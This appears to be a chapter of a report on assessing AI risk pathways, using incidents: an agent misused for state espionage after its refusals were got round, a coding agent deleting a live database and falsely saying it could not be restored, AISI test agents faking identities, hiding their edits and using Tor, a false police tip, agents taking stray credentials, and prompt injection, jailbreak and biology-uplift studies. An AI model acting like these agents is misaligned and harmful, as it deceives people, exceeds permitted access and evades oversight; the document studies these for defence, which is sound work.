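In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic reported that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. It had detected the activity in mid-September, and it judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

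The attack required several sources of risk: the model could plan and use tools, it knew a good deal about network security, and the attackers had connected it to ordinary security-testing software. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests should have blocked this pathway to harm, but the attackers got round it by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into small tasks that each looked harmless. The model then surveyed targets, looked for weaknesses, obtained login details and sorted through stolen data. The last dangerous situation before the harm was the attackers' access to private systems, and the harm was the loss of confidential information.

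Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from surveying a target to attacking it, and to decide what data to take. Most of these decisions required judgement or would have had serious consequences if wrong.

The model's errors slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, people were doing some of the error recovery that the agent did not do itself.

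Security researchers criticised the report, mainly because outsiders could verify little of it. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that companies usually include in these disclosures, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, which other companies use to check whether they were also targets. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who objected. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told the news site Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get such good work from models that often frustrate everyone else. Other critics noted that the attackers used familiar tools and had little success, and that Anthropic had a commercial interest in portraying its model as powerful. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

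The figure of 80 to 90% deserves particular caution because Anthropic did not explain how it counted the work, and a share of actions doesn't show how much each action mattered. If an agent takes a thousand actions and a person makes five decisions, the person's share is tiny, yet any of the five could have ended the campaign. The figure also doesn't measure uplift. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more staff, and the report includes no such comparison.

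Doubts about whether a model could do this much of the work are now much weaker, because models completed AISI's 32-step attack without human help five months later. An assessor can safely use the case as evidence that the pathway exists and that attackers will try it. But doubts about uplift remain, so the case gives little basis for estimating how much additional harm the model caused.

### An accident pathway: the deleted database

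In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He was building an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. About nine days into the trial, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make any changes without his permission.

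In the explanation he published, the agent wrote that a database query had returned no results, that it had treated the empty result as a problem to fix, and that it had run a command that changed the database without asking him. It also wrote that it had "panicked". A model produces such an explanation afterward, in answer to a question, and the explanation may not describe what actually caused the action. A log of the commands is better evidence, and an assessor investigating a case like this should ask for one.

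The agent's second mistake is easier to verify. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

The source of risk was the agent's ability to continue on its own after something unexpected happened, which is also what makes an agent useful. A simpler program would have displayed an error and stopped. The hazard arose because the agent had permission to change live data and the only safeguard was a written instruction. The false assumption led to a destructive command, and no person or program checked the command before it ran. A fault tree for this accident would join these conditions with an AND gate. If the agent had worked on a copy of the database, Lemkin would have lost a few minutes to the same mistaken plan.

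Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without carrying it out. Separating the databases reduces the damage from a wrong belief, and the planning mode gives a person the chance to spot it first, but neither changes the model's ability to plan.

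The case is still relevant, although the agent dates from 2025. Newer agents probably make fewer errors of this kind per step, but people give them longer tasks and use them far more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 customers each have an agent take 30 actions a day, and that one action in a million permanently destroys data. One of the customers would then lose data about every three days, even though 99.9999% of actions would not cause a loss.

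## Specialised scientific knowledge

A good plan is of little use to someone who does not know how to carry out each step. In biology and chemistry, that knowledge usually takes years of training, and the scarcity of people who have it has been a barrier to anyone who wants to make a weapon. A model with the same expertise could weaken that barrier. Domain knowledge is therefore a source of risk, although most people use it for medicine, farming and industry.

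Getting a result in the laboratory takes four kinds of biological knowledge, which assessments often treat as one. Growing ordinary cells in a dish is a harmless example of such work.

| What the person needs | When growing cells | Main evidence about AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Knowing what conditions the cells need | Written questions |
| Troubleshooting | Working out why a batch died | Written questions by specialists |
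| Hands-on skill | Handling the cells without contaminating them | Trials in a real laboratory |
| Materials | Cells, equipment and a suitable room | Very little |

A language model can supply facts, describe laboratory techniques and help with troubleshooting, but it cannot do the physical work or provide materials. According to an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, AI companies and biosafety specialists generally think a model crosses a critical threshold when its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. The brief adds that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

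### Expert-level question sets

The best-known test of troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote the questions about practical problems in laboratory experiments, excluding explicitly hazardous material. Experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

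A companion test covers work with human pathogens. SecureBio considers a score of 31% to be above that of the median expert, and every model compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48.3% and 61%. The comparison is approximate because the experts answered only questions from their own fields, while the models answered the whole set.

ProtocolQA tests a similar skill with 82 multiple-choice questions. The questions use published laboratory protocols with errors introduced by changing or removing steps. The model reads about the disappointing result and must identify the correction.

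Beating human experts no longer distinguishes one model from another. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts Meta's Code World Model, which was built for programming, roughly level with human experts on the two SecureBio tests, even though it did no better than other open models. If an assessor uses the expert average as a warning threshold, almost every model will reach it.

A high test score is good evidence that a model can apply specialist knowledge to a problem when a specialist has described it in technical language and included the details that matter. A beginner whose cell culture has died may not know which details to include, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

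### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether this knowledge carries over to laboratory work. The experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A randomly chosen half had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Both groups could search the web and watch videos.

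The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one commonly used in gene therapy.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

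These results are compatible with a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). They had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

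An average is also an imperfect guide to misuse, because one unusually able person could matter more than a hundred typical ones. The researchers looked for subgroups that benefited more, such as people with more experience of AI, and found none. Only the cell-growing task had enough successes for them to check this.

Part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from how people used the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI users' opinion of the models fell between weeks two and eight, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

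The models also made mistakes. In a task assembling pieces of DNA, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A more accurate model could fix this failure without any improvement in users' dexterity. The trial used models from 2025, so its estimate is better treated as a measurement of that generation than as a limit on later ones.

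### Repeating something known, or making something new

A beginner who wants to repeat published work mostly lacks troubleshooting ability, practice and materials. An expert team already has trained staff and a laboratory, and may lack only an original design or one rare specialism. Because their bottlenecks differ, a trial with undergraduates is weak evidence about the expert team. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research centre GovAI, confines its analysis to lone actors and very small groups for this reason, and leaves state programmes to a separate analysis.

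Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for each pathway. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models cross this threshold, and applies the corresponding safeguards as though they do. The second threshold concerns new weapons, and most of the company's recent tests with human participants are relevant to it.

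In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates designed ways to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each biologist worked with an expert in using language models, and every pair had access to Claude Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

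This was Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence that a model could replace a specialist, but it came from only six teams. If specialist training made no difference, generalists would take the top two places in one out of five such exercises by chance. No team worked without the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results suggest that the model narrowed the gap between generalists and specialists, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

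Results were less impressive in tests closer to weapons work. In June, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios on paper. The teams reported that it gave moderate to high help with most steps, and the least help with acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but the comparison group was very small.

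In September, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

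Reviewers said that both models combined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and tended to accept a user's plan instead of challenging it. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the designs would work, so all this evidence is limited to written work.

AI models may change the expert pathway faster by running software than by answering questions. Biologists use specialised programs to predict and design molecules, and many of these are hard to operate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that agents can already choose and run several such tools in early tests. An assessor who examined only a model's own knowledge would miss what it can do with programs that outperform it at this work.

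### The revised weapons threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report judged its models against the new definition of the second threshold that the company had adopted in late May. A model now crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Under the policy's footnotes, the weapons must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates to do the whole job, from design to use, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

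"Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is useful because each new model would look like a small step if the baseline were updated as AI improved.

Anthropic briefly explained that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but objects that the new wording excludes other ways a model could help. He also argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a threshold when a model is about to reach it.

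The objection matters in practice. In June, the month after the revision, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but had not crossed it, because it could not replace most world-class experts. The company also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. The model might have crossed a threshold based on how much it helps. The new wording is easier to test, since assessors can compare generalists with specialists. But a team that already employs the specialist could benefit greatly from the model without affecting the result of that comparison.

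Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology in the public version of Mythos 5 regardless of the model's classification, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes making this practice explicit by adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model eases particular bottlenecks.

An outside group examined the public evidence and reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about Mythos 5.1. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* still criticises the company for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for disclosing no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

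### What a user can get out of a model

Developers usually test biological knowledge on a version of the model without safeguards. They train the public version to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters, called classifiers, to block them. To get the knowledge from this version, a user first has to find a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past these defences.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with biological or chemical weapons. The last column of the table is calculated from the biological figures, on the assumption that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success.

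| Model (November 2026) | Biological | Chemical | Attempts for an even chance of one biological success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% | 24 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% | 21 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% | 11 |

These rates look low for one attempt and high for a persistent attacker, but the assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming figures, which also cover other hazards, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but the pattern suggests that success depends heavily on skill. An unskilled attacker may fail hundreds of times, while someone with a working jailbreak can reuse it until the developer notices.

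Breaking a model's safeguards is also only the first step towards harm. The forbidden answer may be wrong, or the user may be unable to apply it. The beginners in the Cambridge trial gained little even though they had no filters to defeat. Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work from a model takes considerable expertise in both the science and the use of models. Estimating the probability of an attack therefore requires estimates for the later steps as well as the safeguard failure rate.

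Some failures involve no jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from contractors who were giving feedback on its models. About 50,000 people took part in those conversations, according to Zvi. Testers who attack the public version of a model would not find a gap like this. The published rates also do not apply to models with downloadable weights, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

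Failure rates also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a tracker on which models' scores change from one day to the next, evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that developers have no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. An assessor should record the date and model version for any failure rate.

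### Confident wrong advice

The same knowledge can also lead to accidents. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it got 42% of the questions wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so its error rate on routine work should be much lower, but laboratory workers are most likely to want help with hard questions.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 gave doses and yields that were guesses, and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more after scaling. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 reported that it presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, so the only way to tell was to work them out again. Anthropic's external testers added that the model often identified a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. Reviewers used a version without safety training, in which Anthropic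 thinks some of these problems may be worse.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model to convert an adult dose for a small child, and the answer is ten times too high. The source of risk is the model's knowledge of medicine together with its tendency to sound certain, and the hazard is an incorrect dose that looks correct. The pathway to harm ends if a colleague recalculates the dose, but the error may reach the child if the hospital has replaced that colleague with the same model.

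Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their later work. The same errors therefore hinder incompetent attackers and endanger honest beginners. Making a model more accurate reduces accidents but also makes misuse easier, and an assessor has to account for both effects.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who think the biological risk is overstated usually emphasise *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how learned by practice and by watching others, and hard to write down. On this view, a model trained mostly on text has little of it to pass on. The Cambridge trial partly supports them, since test scores above those of experts came with almost no gain in completed work.

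The trial also contains evidence against them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded using only the internet. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than specialists assume, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe in writing. Much of the difficulty lay in the later tasks. In one of those, assembling DNA, the models made factual errors that newer models may not make.

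Sceptics can also point out that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. Zvi accepts this, and thinks nobody is likely to try until well after models have made an attack feasible for some of the people who would attempt one. There is some interest, however. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, someone asked for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO (2026). Such cases show that people ask for help, but not that they could have carried out the work.

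Another disagreement is about how much help is enough. Anthropic expects sustained use of a model to matter more than a single conversation, partly because its models show poor strategic judgement. Zvi replies that a capable group may be stuck on only one or two problems, so one good answer could be enough. This seems right for an expert team, but much less so for a beginner, who has many problems and may not know what they are.

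The sceptics' case is stronger for materials than for tacit knowledge. A model can explain what to buy, but suppliers, laboratories and the law can still prevent the buyer from getting it. Anthropic's teams reported the least help with acquisition and production. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test acquisition, because every participant worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

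## Access to networks, tools and permissions

Software agents need networks, tools and permissions to act, much as biologists need a stocked laboratory. For example, a model can write an email but can't send it until somebody gives the model an account.

Suppose a dental practice puts a language model on its website to answer questions about opening hours. If the model makes a mistake, a patient may turn up when the practice is closed. If the practice connects the same model to its appointment book, a mistake could cancel a week of appointments. If it also gives the model access to patients' records, a stranger might prompt the model to reveal them. The model has the same capabilities, knowledge and propensities in all three cases, but different affordances.

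The *deployer*, meaning the organisation that puts a model to use, chooses most of these affordances. The practice could disconnect the appointment book in a minute, whereas changing the model's abilities or tendencies usually requires the developer to retrain it. Restricting access is therefore often the easiest way to interrupt a harm pathway. The drawback is that the receptionist has to do whatever the model no longer can.

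### What each kind of access adds

Internet access combines several permissions. An agent that can read web pages may pick up false information or hidden instructions. If it can also fill in forms, upload files and open accounts, it can affect people who have never heard of it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict allowlist where possible, which blocks all destinations except approved ones. It also recommends sending any remaining traffic through a monitored gateway.

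An assessor should test whether a system can reach the internet, because the people running it can be wrong about this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations' systems.

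Tool permissions can also be wider than they look. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports on a simulation by the security company Aikido, in which an agent managed bookings at a gym. The gym's website enforced a one-week booking limit, but the server behind it did not. The agent got round the limit in nine of ten runs by sending requests directly to the server. In two runs it cancelled another member's reservation, which the server allowed because it didn't check who owned the reservation. Aikido had not told the agent to exploit any flaw. An assessor looking for such hazards has to list what the server accepts as well as what the website offers.

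Credentials are passwords and the digital tokens that programs use in their place. Whoever holds one usually gets every right attached to its account, including rights the task doesn't need. An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the model obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, which makes a stolen credential useful for hours instead of years.

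A low success rate is less of an obstacle for a model that works quickly. In another of the July incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found an organisation it could break into. Running many copies of an agent can also multiply its mistakes, since a hundred agents with the same flawed instruction can all make the same error before anyone reads the first log. The US agencies advise operators to limit communication between agents and, where possible, to discard the infrastructure after a single use, so that one agent cannot leave anything behind for the next.

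A lack of money can slow an agent down without stopping it. In the July incident that led to the stolen credentials, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on a public software registry, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all failed. It then found a free email provider that did not require one.

Computing resources affect what an agent can do as well as how often it can try. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability, including the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test with a low limit may therefore understate what a well-funded user could achieve.

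How a developer releases a model determines who controls its tools, permissions and speed. A company that runs the model on its own computers can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and control these settings themselves, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Restrictions on a closed model may therefore delay an attacker's access to a given level of cyber ability by only a few months.

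### The UK institute's incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks of the kind it uses to test cyberattack skills. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

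AISI gave the agents the access they needed. The institute connected them to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because earlier experience had not shown that models with safety training needed such instructions. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules.

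In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to complete the challenge through a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

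The pathway ended there because a maintainer refused the change and a member of the public, who suspected the code, opened it only inside an isolated environment. If the maintainer had approved the change, the terminal hazard would have been malicious code in software that other people install. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

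The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The agent had used Tor to get round some of the restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents' actions as they happened, and general security monitoring caught the activity only because the traffic was unusual.

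According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because the filters were off and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI also could not establish when the agents believed their targets were real and when they treated them as part of a fictional test.

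After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It was then able to resume most of its testing. Its cyber tests no longer include internet access by default, and staff must justify it each time.

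Many legitimate security tools are on GitHub, so an allowlist that approved the whole site would have left the agent's main route open. To block that route while keeping the tools available, a gateway would have to let agents download files but prevent them from opening accounts or posting anything.

### Anthropic's October report

The AISI agents were among the most capable available and were working on an attack, but a less capable agent that isn't working on an attack can also cause trouble on a real website. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

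Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model landed on a page about a killing, with a form for tips from the public. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

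Claude needed little access to submit a false tip to the police. It needed a connection to live websites and permission to press a submit button, but no password, money or special skill. The form accepted text from anyone, as a tip line has to. The false statement entered the police department's records, and it could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam marking prevented the harm, but no one had designed it as a safeguard against AI agents.

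Detection took much longer than at AISI. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it from Anthropic in early October and called the delay "unacceptable". A system that blocked form submissions could have prevented the tip, and one that flagged submissions immediately would have let Anthropic warn the police the same night.

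The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The others mostly involved models that met an obstacle and worked around it:

| What the model was doing | What it did | Access it used |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific analysis that needed a university's online tool | Exploited a software flaw to run commands on the university's server | A connection to a badly secured server |
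| Work with a local government's property map | Found working access tokens in a settings file and queried the server directly | Credentials left in public view |
| A researcher's statistics project | Took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee | Credentials left in public view |

Anthropic calls this propensity "persistence", and its consequences depended on the model's access. Without a connection to live websites, the same persistence would have ended in an error message. Anthropic views the false tip differently, as example content that the model produced for its task without intending to mislead anyone. The police still received a false statement, so the model's intention makes little difference to the severity of the harm.

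Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline, began to adjust its training, and built a tool that blocked all the described cases when tested on them. This is the least the tool should do, since its designers already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent verification. Outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of how many cases there were and how much they mattered.

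The incident also shows why written instructions are a weak way to limit access. The model's instructions covered logins, purchases and personal data but still left a gap. The Australian guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A deployer who removes a permission does not have to foresee every way an agent might misuse it.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

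None of these incidents needed an outside attacker, but an attacker can also use an agent's access through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. The planted document that made an assistant leak private data worked this way. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

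Prompt injection can let an attacker use an AI agent's permissions without having an account on the victim's system. If an employee lets an agent read the company's files and send messages, a stranger who gets the agent to follow their instructions can do both. Greater access therefore increases the harm from a successful injection, even when the model's resistance to injection stays the same.

In June 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an AI agent to data theft: it has access to private data, it reads content that an outsider could have written, and it has a way to send data out. An ordinary email account provides all three, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, so a deployer can grant all three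 without noticing.

The theft is impossible if any one of the three is removed, although other hazards remain. The table shows how this works for an assistant that handles a company's email.

| What the deployer removes | How | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the assistant a separate, empty mailbox for public enquiries | Make it send rude or false replies |
| Outsiders' content | Let it read only messages that trusted staff have written | Take over a staff member's account and write from there |
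| A way to send data out | Let it read and summarise, with no power to send messages or open web pages | Make it give the employee a false summary |

Removing an AI system's tools for sending messages is not enough to stop it from sending data out, because even permission to open a web page can give it a way to do so.

Willison's condition is a useful test for leaks but not a general test of safety. An agent that reads outsiders' content and can delete files could do serious damage even with no access to private data and no way to send data out. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database did so without any attacker involved. After checking for the three-part combination, an assessor still has to consider the worst use of each of the agent's other permissions.

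Developers have made prompt injection harder, but not hard enough for a deployer to rely on the model's resistance alone. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a Gray Swan test that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once 34% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. As with jailbreaks, the attempts were evidently not independent, or the last figure would have been about 99%. Those rates are a year old and do not apply to current models, but an attacker can still make many attempts by planting text in many places.

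Deployers often have a person approve an agent's actions, but this safeguard is weakening as agents become more independent. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that began with a request to summarise a web page. Since mid-August 2026, the agent's default setting has let it choose and run tools without asking. According to TNW, each step the agent took was defensible, but nobody had approved the sequence. Requiring approval at every step might not have helped much, since a person who saw one harmless-looking step at a time could have approved them all. Requiring approval before data leaves the system would focus the person's attention on the step where the harm occurs.

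The US agencies in effect treat prompt injection as misuse rather than as an accident. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an injected instruction as an adversary's instruction. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a company that counted only control incidents would omit successful injections from its figures. The two kinds of event can also overlap. One of the AISI agents attempted prompt injection without being instructed to, when it tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI systems.

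### The testers' dilemma

AISI connected its agents to the internet because real attackers look things up, download tools and open accounts. Testers who withhold internet access will probably underestimate what an attacker could do with an agent, but granting it may harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

Specialists disagree about how serious AISI's error was. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he had reservations about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." His objection does not rule out testing with realistic access, provided that somebody can see what the agents are doing and stop them.

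Isolating the agents is safer, but isolation can fail. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July and AISI's on 4 August. The US agencies now advise operators to assume, when designing security controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

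Failures of isolation can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents. The company had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the break-in, so a lack of complaints does not show that isolation held. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

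Testers can avoid some of the danger by simulating the internet, with imitation websites and invented people. In September, AISI used simulations to study the behaviour it had seen in July, so no real software project was at risk. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

A model may behave differently when it believes its surroundings are fake, and Anthropic's July incidents show how unreliable that judgement can be. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued.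 A newer research model stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend, but they make it risky to assume that a model will behave the same way outside a simulation as in one. A model might misbehave only where it expects no consequences, or it might mistake a real company for part of a simulation.

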